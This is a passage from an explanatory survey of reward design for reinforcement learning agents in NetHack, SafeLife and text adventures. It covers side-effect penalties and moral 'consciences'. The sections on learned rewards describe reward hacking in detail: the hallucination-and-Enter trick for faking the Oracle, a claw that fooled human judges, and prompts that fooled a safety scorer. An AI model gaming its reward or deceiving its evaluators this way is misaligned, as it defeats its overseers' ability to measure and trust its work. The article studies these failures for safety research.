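That gain changes during the game. With c set to 30, killing the kitten in the example, which is worth 20 points, would leave the agent worse off. But killing a pet that has reached level 3 earns 52 points immediately, so the agent would still gain. It might learn to let its pet grow up before killing it. A penalty of 1,000 would avoid this problem, although neural network training is sensitive to the scale of the reward, as Ibarz and colleagues warned.

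The greater weakness is that the penalty covers only what the designer thought of. The agent could still let its pet starve, kick it without killing it, or attack peaceful characters. If the designer instead penalises every death of the pet, the agent can avoid the risk by leaving the animal behind at the first staircase. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes the general difficulty that an action can have many effects, and nobody can list and penalise all the bad ones.

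### A cap on the number of harms

A designer may find it easier to say how often harm is acceptable than how many points it should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning uses a limit of this kind:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] \leq d$$

Here c_t is 1 on a step in which the agent kills its pet and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the killings in an episode. The cap d is the highest average that the designer accepts, and 0.05 would mean one killing in 20 games. A common way to solve such a problem is to turn it into a single quantity, the Lagrangian:

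$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] - \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big] - d\Big), \qquad \lambda \geq 0$$

The multiplier λ acts as a penalty for each killing, and training sets its size. The agent learns to increase the Lagrangian, while a second rule raises λ when the agent exceeds the cap and lowers λ when the agent stays below it.

Suppose λ starts at 0, the agent kills its pet in 99.4% of games, and the cap on that rate is 0.05. If each update adds the difference between the rate and the cap, λ rises by 0.944 at a time. After 22 updates it is above 20, and killing the kitten in the example no longer gives the agent a net gain. Once the agent changes its behaviour and the rate drops below the cap, λ falls. Ideally it settles near the value at which the agent just meets the cap. The designer doesn't need to know how many points killing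 a kitten earns, and if killing pets becomes more valuable, λ rises to match.

The cap applies to an average, so the agent may cause as much harm as the cap allows. It could spare every kitten and kill pets only in the 5% of games where doing so earns the most. A cap of zero would rule this out in principle, but an agent that still tries random actions will occasionally kill its pet, so λ would keep rising. Many pets would also die in training before λ grew large enough. The designer still has to define harm, and Turner and colleagues point out that listing every constraint is difficult in the same way as writing a complete reward.

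Adjustable penalties are also used to train language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes LEASH, a method that controls answer length with a Lagrangian multiplier. The penalty grows when answers exceed the target length and shrinks when they are shorter. But the survey finds that developers who have to balance several aims, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, typically use fixed weighted sums, as Motif does. It also warns that each extra reward gives the agent something new to exploit.

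### A general penalty on side effects

Both the penalty and the cap require someone to specify the pet as something to protect. Other research aims to discourage damage in general, including damage the designer never considered. This requires a measure of damage that works in many settings, and *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) calls finding one a major difficulty.

Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues tested, measures damage by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals:

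$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\text{wait})\big|$$

R is the ordinary reward for taking action a in state s, and R′ is the reward that the agent trains on. The designer supplies n auxiliary goals, which can be unrelated to the task. For each goal, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could achieve after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, wait) is the best it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is λ times the average difference between the two. The penalty for moving a crate is small because the agent can move it back, but the penalty for breaking something permanently can be large.

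Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns rewards for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. The world also contains fragile green cells, which don't affect the reward, and the agent was never told that they mattered. The researchers compared the green cells at the end of each episode with the arrangement that would have formed if the agent had done nothing.

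Its only auxiliary goal was also arbitrary. The researchers let an agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress each screen into a single number, and used that number as the auxiliary reward. Compared with agents trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, the results were:

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% as many | Higher |
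| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% as many | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% as many | About the same |

A simpler penalty on every difference from the starting state protected the green cells better in two of the tasks where little moved by itself. But with this penalty, the agent usually earned no reward in the task with yellow cells, because the world kept changing whatever the agent did.

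The higher rewards are surprising, because a penalty can't improve the best possible policy for the original task. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty may have helped the agents learn, which is possible because trained agents rarely find the best policy. Motif's agents also scored higher while killing fewer pets. In both cases, less harm came with better performance only because the original agents had not found the best policy.

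Choosing the method's strength setting, λ, raises the same problem as the inequality. As Turner and colleagues raised λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving. In NetHack, if killing the kitten changed the auxiliary value by 2, λ would have to exceed 10 to outweigh a gain of 20 points. The same λ would also apply to opening a door by force, going down a staircase or killing a newt. A newt's death is as permanent as a kitten's, and the formula doesn't distinguish companions from other creatures. An arbitrary auxiliary goal might not depend on the kitten, in which case the agent would receive no penalty for killing it.

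The SafeLife results are also limited because Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents in their training environments, and side effects tended to increase as the number of environments grew. NetHack creates a new dungeon for every game and hides most of each level until the hero explores it. The researchers had not yet tested their method in worlds that the agent can only partly observe.

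## How can a well-meant learned reward go wrong?

If a learned reward is too weak to protect the kitten, the agent remains about as harmful as before. But a learned reward can also lead to misbehaviour that the agent was previously too unskilled to discover. The clearest example comes from the Motif experiments, on the hardest task that Klissarov and colleagues tried.

### Finding the Oracle without leaving the first level

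In the oracle task, the agent earns a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, who lives on the fifth level or deeper. Agents trained only on this reward never found the Oracle and learned nothing useful. Agents trained only on Motif's reward played sensibly but didn't find the Oracle either. When Klissarov and colleagues added the two rewards, the agents succeeded in about 30% of games. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

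The researchers then looked at what the successful agents were doing, and found that they almost never went past the first level. They had learned the following routine:

1. The agent stays near the start and survives, often for thousands of steps, until it meets a yellow mold. This is one particular monster among hundreds, so the agent may have to wait a long time.
2. It kills the mold and immediately eats the corpse, which makes the hero hallucinate.
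3. While the hero hallucinates, the game shows every monster as some other, randomly chosen creature. A jackal might look like a yeti.
4. The agent finds a monster and stands beside it without attacking, although it would normally fight.
5. Sooner or later the monster looks like the Oracle. The environment checks only whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the hero, so it records a success.

A NetHack player who read about this doubted that it could work so often. The Oracle is one of about 385 possible appearances, so if each is equally likely and the image changes once a turn, the chance of seeing the Oracle within n turns is

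$$1 - \left(\tfrac{384}{385}\right)^n$$

This reaches 30% only after about 137 turns. A beginner's hero would probably not survive that long beside a hostile monster, and the hallucination lasts only about 200 turns.

One of Motif's two lead researchers re-examined the agent's behaviour and found that pressing Enter changes the hallucinated image without any game time passing, so the monster never gets a turn to attack. The agent can stand beside it and press Enter until the Oracle appears. The same formula gives a 63% chance of success after 385 presses and about 93% after 1,000. The environment's usual penalty of 0.001 for an action that takes no game time would add up to only 1 point over 1,000 presses, against a reward of 50.

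Most of the failures therefore probably happen earlier, when the agent dies or never meets a yellow mold.

### Repairing the task

Klissarov and colleagues fixed the task with a new version, "oracle-sober", in which the agent succeeds only if it stands next to the Oracle while not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this version, though less often than the original. Motif can therefore help an agent reach the real Oracle, but the 30% from the first experiment doesn't measure how often it does so.

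The problem was easy to fix once the researchers had seen it. The success rate alone could not reveal it, because it counts a hallucinated Oracle the same as a real one. Recording the dungeon level at the moment of success would have revealed it, since the real Oracle is never on the first level.

Automatic checks can look for such mismatches. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built six detectors and ran them on agents in 15 environments, including five Atari games. On 2,156 expert-labelled episodes, the detectors found about 82% of the cases of reward hacking, and about 78% of the episodes they flagged were real cases. Most of this work concerns hand-written rewards, not rewards learned from judgements.

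One of the six detectors is for wireheading, in which an agent interferes with its own reward or perception. Motif's researchers have used this word for the oracle trick, because the agent changes what it sees. But the detector checks for altered reward signals and unauthorised access to the reward code. The trick involves neither, since the code works as written, so the detector would probably miss it. The detector that compares the training reward with a separate measure of the true goal would be a better choice, but someone has to supply that measure, such as the dungeon level.

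### Is "misalignment by composition" something new?

Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition. They define it as misbehaviour that emerges when an agent optimises a combination of rewards, although optimising each reward alone leads to aligned behaviour. They suspect it could also affect chatbots, whose developers often combine several rewards in training.

Adding rewards can certainly have this effect in principle. Suppose an agent has three possible policies, with these invented returns:

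| Policy | Reward A | Reward B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour of one kind | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Good behaviour of another kind | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Misbehaviour | 7 | 7 | 14 |

A perfect learner would behave well under reward A or reward B alone, but misbehave under their sum. The misbehaviour earns the highest total only because it scores fairly well on both.

The oracle case doesn't fit this pattern. The task reward gives 50 for a hallucinated Oracle, the same as for a real one, whether or not the agent also receives Motif's reward. If an agent could succeed in 30% of games by hallucinating and in 10% by walking, the expected task reward would be 15 for hallucinating and 5 for walking (before discounting). A perfect learner with these options would hallucinate under the task reward alone. The agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on that reward were aligned only in the weak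 sense that they never learned to do anything useful, including hallucinating an Oracle.

The learned reward trained the agent to survive and fight, which was the missing skill, and it may also have encouraged eating corpses. Two of the highest-ranked messages under the default prompt are questions about whether to eat a corpse, one of a rothe and one of a sewer rat. An agent that has learned to kill monsters and stand on their corpses is already close to the first half of the trick. But Klissarov and colleagues didn't test which parts of the learned reward mattered.

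Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40% and treat the case as "a familiar kind of reward hacking" by a much more competent agent. This seems the better description of the cause, because the flaw was in the task from the start and a stronger exploration method might have found it without any language model. They conclude that nobody should assume an environment is free of such flaws just because earlier agents didn't find them.

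*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reaches a similar view from a different type of experiment. It tested language models in AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games designed to expose unsafe behaviour. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures, which the paper attributes to capable models optimising a stand-in for the real goal. These rewards weren't learned from judgements, so the result supports the general point about capability more than any claim about Motif.

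However, greater skill doesn't always lead to more reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues describe Minecraft agents that first imitated videos of human players and then trained on rewards for obtaining items. By clicking on a recipe and closing the inventory at the right moment, an agent could make an item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that had imitated a broad range of videos learned this trick and couldn't make a pickaxe, because it had no real crafting table. An agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of human games avoided this problem. The researchers who trained it thought this was because people reliably make tables and simple tools in those minutes.

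The second Minecraft agent already knew how to do the job properly, and doing so led to more reward later. In NetHack, reaching the real Oracle was much harder than the trick and earned nothing extra. Skill is most dangerous when an agent can manage the trick but not the task. An agent skilled enough to reach level 5 quickly and safely might stop waiting for yellow molds, because discounting favours the faster route.

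One experiment could largely decide whether combining the two rewards itself matters. Researchers could give an agent the necessary skills another way, such as by having it imitate human players, and then train it on the task reward alone. If it also learned to hallucinate the Oracle, Motif's reward contributed only those skills. If it walked to the Oracle while the agent with both rewards hallucinated, something specific to the combination would have to explain the difference.

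Testing two rewards separately isn't enough to show developers what an agent will do when the rewards are added together. Here, separate tests would have shown one agent that did nothing useful and another that played sensibly, with no hint of what the sum would produce. Separate tests are especially inadequate if one of the agents is too weak to expose the flaws in its own reward.

### A small change to the prompt

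Klissarov and colleagues repeated the oracle experiment with a reworded prompt for Llama 2. Agents trained on the resulting reward and the same task reward learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle.

The two prompts give almost the same instructions. The reworded version calls the two texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", adds an instruction to comment on uncertainty, and the question is which message is more likely to show improvement towards the goal. Neither version mentions hallucination or the Oracle. The combat prompt, which raised the rank of attacking the pet, called for a different style of play, but the researchers had no reason to expect a different result from this rewording.

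In the score task, the two prompts led to no significant difference in performance. A developer who tried both prompts only on that task would have concluded that the wording didn't matter.

Klissarov and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompt's wording, which changes Llama 2's choices, and therefore the learned reward and what the agent learns. They do not identify which choices made the difference. The reworded prompt may have lowered the value of messages about corpses, or raised the value of those about stairs. Training can then amplify a small initial difference. An agent that goes downstairs slightly more often has less time to wait for a mold on the first level, and so has fewer chances to discover the trick and repeat it.

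Two prompts are too few to show how common the bad outcome is. The reworded prompt might be one of many safe versions or a lucky exception. It also isn't a repair, because the task still rewards a hallucinated Oracle, and a better agent, or one trained for longer, could still discover that.

The evidence on model size has a similar gap. Larger versions of Llama 2 gave better rewards for reaching the third dungeon level, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report results for smaller judges on the oracle task. A larger model's reward might lead the agent towards the stairs, or it might make the agent more capable, so that it finds the hallucination trick sooner. Success rates on the dungeon-level task can't show which effect is stronger, because that task has no known equivalent of the trick.

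*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the effect of size more directly, though outside games and for the model being trained rather than the judge. It varies that model's size from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, along with the reward design and the learning algorithm. It tracks the reward, how often models exploit it, and how far it departs from a trusted assessment. Repeating Motif's comparison of model sizes with measures like these would be more informative than another graph of success rates.

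### Loops that keep paying

The oracle trick exploited the task reward, but an agent can also exploit the learned reward. The simplest way is to repeat an event with a positive value. Motif's agents got stuck in such loops when the researchers removed the discount for repeated messages.

A short calculation shows how strong this attraction can be. Suppose a message has a value of 0.5 and the agent can produce it every ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.999 and no discount for repetition, continuing forever is worth

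$$\frac{0.5}{1 - 0.999^{10}} \approx 50$$

A new event with a value of 1 adds little by comparison. When Motif divides each reward by the cube of the count, the same loop is worth at most 0.6, so the agent does better by looking for something new.

This protection works only if repeated messages are recognised, and the count treats any rewording as a new message. Dharna and colleagues describe a similar weakness in an agent that played Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for reaching screens that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left the first room and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing screens different enough to earn the reward. Whidden solved the problem by requiring a larger difference between screens.

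Hallucination could defeat Motif's count in the same way. It changes the names of monsters in NetHack's messages as well as their appearance on the map, so killing three newts could produce three different messages and three full rewards. Klissarov and colleagues don't report that any agent exploited this. If one did, the learned reward would have given it an incentive to hallucinate, even without the oracle task, in addition to the skill.

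### A preference for longer messages

Llama 2's preference for longer messages is partly justified in NetHack, since a blank message reports nothing and a long one may describe an object worth having. But the bias could weaken the discount for repetition. A long message often reports several events from the same turn, and each combination of events has its own count. Ten kinds of event can form 45 different pairs. An agent that causes several events at once could therefore receive higher values and avoid the discount more often. Klissarov and colleagues didn't measure how much of their agents' reward came from such messages.

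*AutoRule* (2025), which proposes rewards based on explicit rules, cites earlier findings that the learned reward models used to train chatbots can rely too heavily on the length of an answer. In one of those studies, training a language model with length as the only reward gave results comparable to training with a learned reward model. A reward can therefore appear to work well while measuring something much simpler than quality.

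A bias towards longer text is probably less serious for Motif than for a chatbot, because a chatbot can lengthen its own answers, while a NetHack agent can only influence which messages the game shows. It would be easy to test for the bias by padding messages with neutral words and seeing whether their values rise.

### When training finds the reward model's mistakes

A reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead an agent, because training favours whatever has the highest value, and some values are high only by mistake. Suppose 1,000 messages describe events that don't help the hero, so their correct value is 0, and the reward model's errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The most overrated event will typically have a value of about 1.6. If going down a staircase has a value of 1, the agent can get more reward from that useless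 event than from the staircase.

Errors in a learned reward can also spread through the learning algorithm. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how they pass into the agent's estimates of future reward and then into its choice of actions, which makes performance vary widely. To avoid this, its method trains the policy directly on the preferences of a model that judges images, without a separate reward model. This removes one source of error, but the judging model can still misinterpret the images.

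Ibarz and colleagues could check for such errors in 2018 because Atari games have a true score to compare with the learned reward. They examined how well their reward models fitted that score and reported several cases of reward hacking, which shows that an agent can exploit a learned reward even when people are the judges.

An agent can also fool the people judging it directly. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, a robot claw was supposed to grasp an object while people judged video of its attempts. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Like the hallucinating NetHack agent, it produced the right image without the event the image was supposed to show. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

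*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images often learn to guess the answer from the text without using the image. One remedy, Vision-SR1, requires the model to describe what it sees and then tests that description with further reasoning. A NetHack reward could similarly check each message against the state of the game before counting it as progress.

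When the reward model stays fixed, a language model can take one of the reward model's mistakes to an extreme. Dharna and colleagues recount how a model trained at OpenAI to write positive text steered every story it was tested on towards a wedding party. In at least one case it ended the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Paul Christiano, whose team trained the model, suggested that the reward model was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

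Changing how the judge gives its verdict can help. The Rainbow Teaming project searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored the results. The search also found prompts that fooled the scorer into marking safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the scores with direct comparisons, which were harder to exploit.

Motif can't make full use of its comparisons because no judge can reconsider a suspicious case once the agent is training. ONI, which learns its reward during play, is better placed to catch new exploits. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* explains that ONI sends the most recent captions to the language model first, which gives it a good chance of judging a new exploit early.

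ONI's simpler rewards also have a weakness, which its researchers acknowledge. A yes-or-no label gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds or a rare artefact, so an agent trained on such labels has little reason to seek larger finds if small ones are easier to reach.

Updating the learned reward during play wouldn't necessarily prevent the oracle trick either. ONI's language model can change its labels for new captions, but those labels don't affect the 50 points for a hallucinated Oracle, which come from the environment.

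## What happens when the reward is built on moral judgements?

Klissarov and colleagues used Motif's language model to judge which message in pairs of NetHack messages meant more progress, never whether an act was wrong. Other researchers, mostly between 2021 and 2023, trained models on judgements of right and wrong and used them to steer agents through text games. Such a model is an artificial conscience if it scores an agent's possible actions and discourages those it rates as wrong.

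Text games suit this approach because the player acts in words. A NetHack agent presses keys, and a moral judge can't easily evaluate a keypress such as "y", so Motif had to use the game's message about what happened next. In a text game, the agent types a command such as "kill lizard" or picks one from a list, and the conscience can judge the command before it takes effect. Most of these systems therefore change the agent's choices directly, and only some change its reward.

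The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the agents completed only a few per cent of most adventure games and their judges were much weaker than today's language models, which can play such games themselves. But the games came with moral labels for thousands of events, so the researchers could count many kinds of harm, while the Motif experiments counted only pet deaths.

### Labelling 25 adventure games

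*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 25 text adventures by Infocom, a leading games company of the 1980s. The set is called Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code. They labelled all 3,712 morally significant passages, so the game outputs the label whenever the agent triggers one of those passages.

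Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the agent or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3:

| Degree | Bad for others | Bad for the agent | Good for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Killing a person, torture | Getting killed | Saving a life |
| 2 | Theft, injury, killing an animal | Getting hurt | Helping a person altruistically |
| 1 | Lying, trespassing, harming an animal | Intoxication, gambling | Repairing something altruistically |

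A failed attempt counts one degree less, but never less than 1. On this scale, killing NetHack's kitten would count as 2 and kicking it as 1, even if the kick missed.

An act receives a bad label if it has a bad side, even if something else might outweigh it. The bad side needs to matter in just one of several traditions, which include law, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Two annotators who independently labelled 42 scenarios agreed on the type of label every time and on the degree 95% of the time. They worked from a shared list of examples, so their agreement measures how consistently they applied the scheme, and other people might still disagree with the scheme itself.

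The labels can also be used to check what the games' own scores reward. When Hendrycks and colleagues followed expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were labelled immoral. One game rewards the player for killing a lizard in a gruesome way, and another gives no reward for helping an old man.

### A conscience that lowers an action's value

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels only for evaluation, so they trained the conscience on a separate collection of everyday moral judgements called ETHICS. They started from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019 that had already been trained on general text. The model receives each command as a short sentence, such as "I kill lizard.", and returns a score for how immoral the action is.

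The agent has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, suggests commands that make sense in the current situation. A second network then estimates each command's value, Q(c, a), which is the return the agent can expect if it gives command a in situation c. The conscience changes that value:

$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - P\cdot\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

Here f(a) is the immorality score and τ is a threshold. The term in the middle is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. A flagged command therefore loses P, which was 10 in all the experiments. The researchers set the threshold so that the conscience wrongly flagged 10% of harmless commands in a separate test.

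The agent picks a command at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to the power of each command's value. Suppose "kill thief" has a value of 6 and "go north" a value of 4 (both invented). Without the conscience, the agent attacks the thief 88% of the time. If the conscience flags the attack, the attack's value drops to −4 and its probability to 0.03%.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as effectively a ban, but if the conscience flags every suggested command, they all lose 10 points and the agent chooses among them as before. The penalty also fails if a flagged command scores much more than 10 points above the alternatives.

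### Less harm, little progress

The researchers trained agents from five starting positions in each game, spaced along an expert walkthrough, because agents that always start at the beginning meet few moral situations. Progress is the share of the remaining points that the agent earns. Immorality is the total severity of the agent's acts in an episode that are bad for others.

| Player | Progress | Immorality | Immorality per percentage point of progress |
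|---|---|---|---|
| Agent choosing suggested commands at random | 0.88% | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| Plain agent | 3.68% | 3.13 | 0.85 |
| Agent with the conscience | 3.64% | 1.90 | 0.52 |
| Agent with perfect moral labels | 3.52% | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Expert walkthrough | 100% | 14.12 | 0.14 |

The conscience lowered immorality by 39%, from 3.13 to 1.90, with almost no loss of progress. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, perhaps because 3.13 is about 65% more than 1.90. The conscience also did better than stopping the plain agent earlier. Stopping early would reduce harm with little loss of points, because the agents earned most of their points early in an episode but kept doing harm at a steady rate.

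The reduction varied widely between games. Two of them, Starcross and Moonmist, account for about half of the total. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by only about a quarter, and it rose in three of them.

The agent with perfect labels followed the same rule but used the game's own labels instead of RoBERTa's scores. Its near-zero immorality suggests that the main weakness was RoBERTa's scoring, not the rule. Given one immoral and one harmless command from the games, RoBERTa rated the immoral one as more immoral only 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

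Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a conscience can reduce immoral behaviour without making the agent less competent. That conclusion covers only the first few per cent of the remaining points in each game, because none of the agents got further on average. A ban might reduce the agent's competence much more in later parts of a game, where a player may need to steal or kill to continue.

### Changing the value or changing the reward

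The same paper tested a version that changes the reward. Whenever the agent takes an action that the judge considers immoral, it loses 0.5 from its reward. Progress was about the same as with changed values, but the agents did more harm:

| Judge | Immorality with changed values | Immorality with changed rewards |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 1.90 | 2.15 |
| Perfect labels | 0.13 | 1.26 |

Changing the value of an immoral act discourages the agent from the first step, whereas changing the reward means the agent has to commit the act before it can learn that the act lowers its reward. The conscience agent did less harm than the plain one throughout training, which matters if harm during training counts too.

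However, the comparison also involves penalties of very different sizes. If a theft earns 5 points and the penalty is 0.5, the agent still gains 4.5, so it has reason to steal even if the judge is perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't report results for a reward penalty of 10, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from where the penalty is applied and how much from its size.

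A penalty in the reward has its own advantage, because it comes after the act and can depend on the act's consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two methods.

Subtracting 10 times the immorality score itself, without a threshold, raised immorality to 2.42 and lowered progress to 3.08%, because small errors in scoring harmless commands then affected every choice. Motif's threshold was meant to remove the same kind of noise.

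### Learning manners from a comic

*Goofus and Gallant* is an American children's comic about two boys in everyday situations. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus always behaves improperly, so each description of what they do is already labelled. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) used the comic to train a model that sorts descriptions of behaviour into normal and norm-breaking. The model was right up to 90% of the time on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text.

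In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues used this model to guide agents in three small text worlds. A normative prior is a model that favours behaviour in line with a society's expectations before the agent has learned anything about its task. Their best design for difficult trade-offs multiplied the policy's raw score for each action by the prior's approval score minus its disapproval score.

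| World | Agent trained only on the task | Agent guided by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Playground: get ready for a match | Learned that helping others was unnecessary | Took helpful or polite actions about 40% of the time |
| Superhero: stop a bank robbery | Took the shorter, violent route | Preferred the peaceful route, but not consistently |
| Clerk: find and stamp forms | Earned the highest score and learned not to help | Helped far more, but earned about 40% of the highest score |

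In Clerk World, the agent loses the chance of a reward for one form whenever it helps a customer or colleague, so helping lowers its score. The result is useful because it measures by how much, which the Jiminy Cricket averages hardly show.

Two other designs multiplied the task reward by the prior's judgement. Agents trained with these designs chose the peaceful route in Superhero World almost every time, but hardly helped anyone in Clerk World. Helping a customer there earns no task reward, so multiplying it by the prior's judgement still gives zero.

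Multiplying the policy's score by the prior's net judgement also has a flaw, at least in the formula as printed. If an action's score is −2 and the net judgement is −1.5, the product is +3, so the agent would become more likely to take an action that had negative values from both the policy and the prior.

The prior's ratings were often strange. On average, it gave "go south" a higher probability of breaking norms (0.365) than "shoot robbers" (0.289). It also rated annoying teammates slightly better than joining the team meeting. The prior rated sentences that crowdworkers wrote to describe each action, and their wording mattered. With two of the three sets of sentences, an agent in Superhero World strongly preferred peaceful actions, but with the third it mixed peaceful and violent ones. Motif's oracle agents were similarly sensitive to the wording of a prompt.

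### Leaving harmful commands off the list

In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) applied the moral judgement earlier, before their agent, GALAD, chose a command. The model that suggests commands has learned to avoid harmful ones, so they are rarely among GALAD's options.

The judge was Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters and training on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations. It was too large to consult at every step of a game. The researchers therefore used it once, on commands from recorded playthroughs of other games, while training a model about a hundred times smaller to suggest commands. For each recorded command a in situation c, that model's loss was

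$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad}\mid c, a)\big)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}}$$

Here L_seq is the usual loss for imitating the recorded command, P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad, and λ is a constant. A command with a 90% probability of being bad counts a tenth as much in the smaller model's training as one with a probability of zero. The agent then trains on the game's ordinary reward.

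Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested GALAD on Jiminy Cricket but ignored the degrees of harm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones:

| Agent | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3.48% | 2.35 |
| Original conscience agent | 3.39% | 1.48 |
| Conscience agent with more recorded play | 3.62% | 2.16 |
| GALAD | 3.76% | 1.26 |
| GALAD trained to favour harmful commands | 3.49% | 2.20 |

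In the reported results, GALAD did 25% less harm and performed 4% better than the next best agents. The 25% refers to harm per percentage point of progress, while total harm fell by 15%. The 4% is a rise from 3.62% to 3.76% of the available points, so GALAD was still far from finishing a game.

The third row shows that the recordings used to teach an agent which commands to suggest can make it more harmful. The original conscience agent learned from human playthroughs. Adding recordings from programs that can play the games perfectly helped the agent get further, but also made it considerably more harmful. Ammanabrolu and colleagues infer that such recordings are biased towards harmful commands. GALAD learned from the same recordings, but Delphi's weighting removed much of the added harm.

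An agent that preferred harmful commands made less progress than GALAD (last row), which suggests that such commands weren't especially useful in these early parts of the games. With a moral penalty added to GALAD's reward, progress fell to 2.45% and harm rose to 1.53, although the judge for that penalty was a smaller version of Delphi.

### Better in ten categories, worse in three

In 2023, Pan and colleagues introduced MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The agent reads a scene and picks an action from a list, so it doesn't have to compose commands. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, count more than 572,000 scenarios in these games. The scenarios' labels cover 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as killing, stealing and spying, and include measures of how much power the agent gains and how much it lowers other characters'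 wellbeing.

In one scene, an old enemy called Renfrew threatens to shoot the hero, but an ally distracts him. The player can shoot Renfrew, grab his rifle or kick his legs away. Eliminating him is one of the game's achievements, so an agent that learns only from achievements has a reason to shoot.

Pan and colleagues gave a reinforcement learning agent a conscience, much like the one in Jiminy Cricket, that lowered the values of harmful actions. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) compared this agent's published results with those of the same agent without the conscience. The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten categories of violation but worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing.

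Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the training data may explain this. MACHIAVELLI counts white lies and lying by omission as deception, but the everyday judgements in ETHICS don't clearly label such acts as wrong. A conscience trained on ETHICS may therefore fail to flag many lies. The two authors also say betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical option, but they couldn't check either explanation because they had no access to the data.

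A third possibility is that the agent replaced one harm with another. If the conscience blocks an attack on a guard, the agent may lie to the guard or sneak past, and both acts would raise the count in a category that the conscience barely covers. Researchers could test this by checking what the agent does in scenes where the conscience has just blocked a violent act.

The three exceptions may not be a stable feature of the method. Mujtaba and colleagues compared similar agents on ten of the games. In their table, an agent that chooses at random scores 100 in each category of harm:

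| Measure | Random agent | Agent trained on points | Agent with a conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game points | 12.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| All violations | 100 | 162 | 106 |
| Killing | 100 | 162 | 102 |
| Deception | 100 | 142 | 98 |
| Trespassing | 100 | 197 | 102 |

Here the conscience reduced harm in all ten categories the researchers measured, which included deception and trespassing but not betrayal. The ten games were the ones with the widest range of labelled harms, so the choice of games may explain why this result differs from the earlier one.

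The table also shows that training on points made the agent much more harmful than random play. The conscience removed nearly all of that increase and reduced the agent's points by about 7%, but the agent was still about as harmful as one that picks actions at random.

### When winning requires a wrong

The Jiminy Cricket walkthroughs are meant to avoid unnecessary immoral acts, but their immorality scores still average 14.12. The score is 34.00 for Zork I and 37.60 for Zork II, while the walkthrough for the detective game Deadline scores zero. An agent with a strict conscience could therefore finish Deadline but would probably get stuck in Zork.

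The Zork I results suggest that in such games, a ban on immoral actions can lower an agent's score more when the judge is more reliable. The plain agent earned 5.32% of the remaining points, while the agent with perfect labels earned only 2.57%. The agent with the imperfect conscience earned 6.49%, but its immorality was almost as high as the plain agent's.

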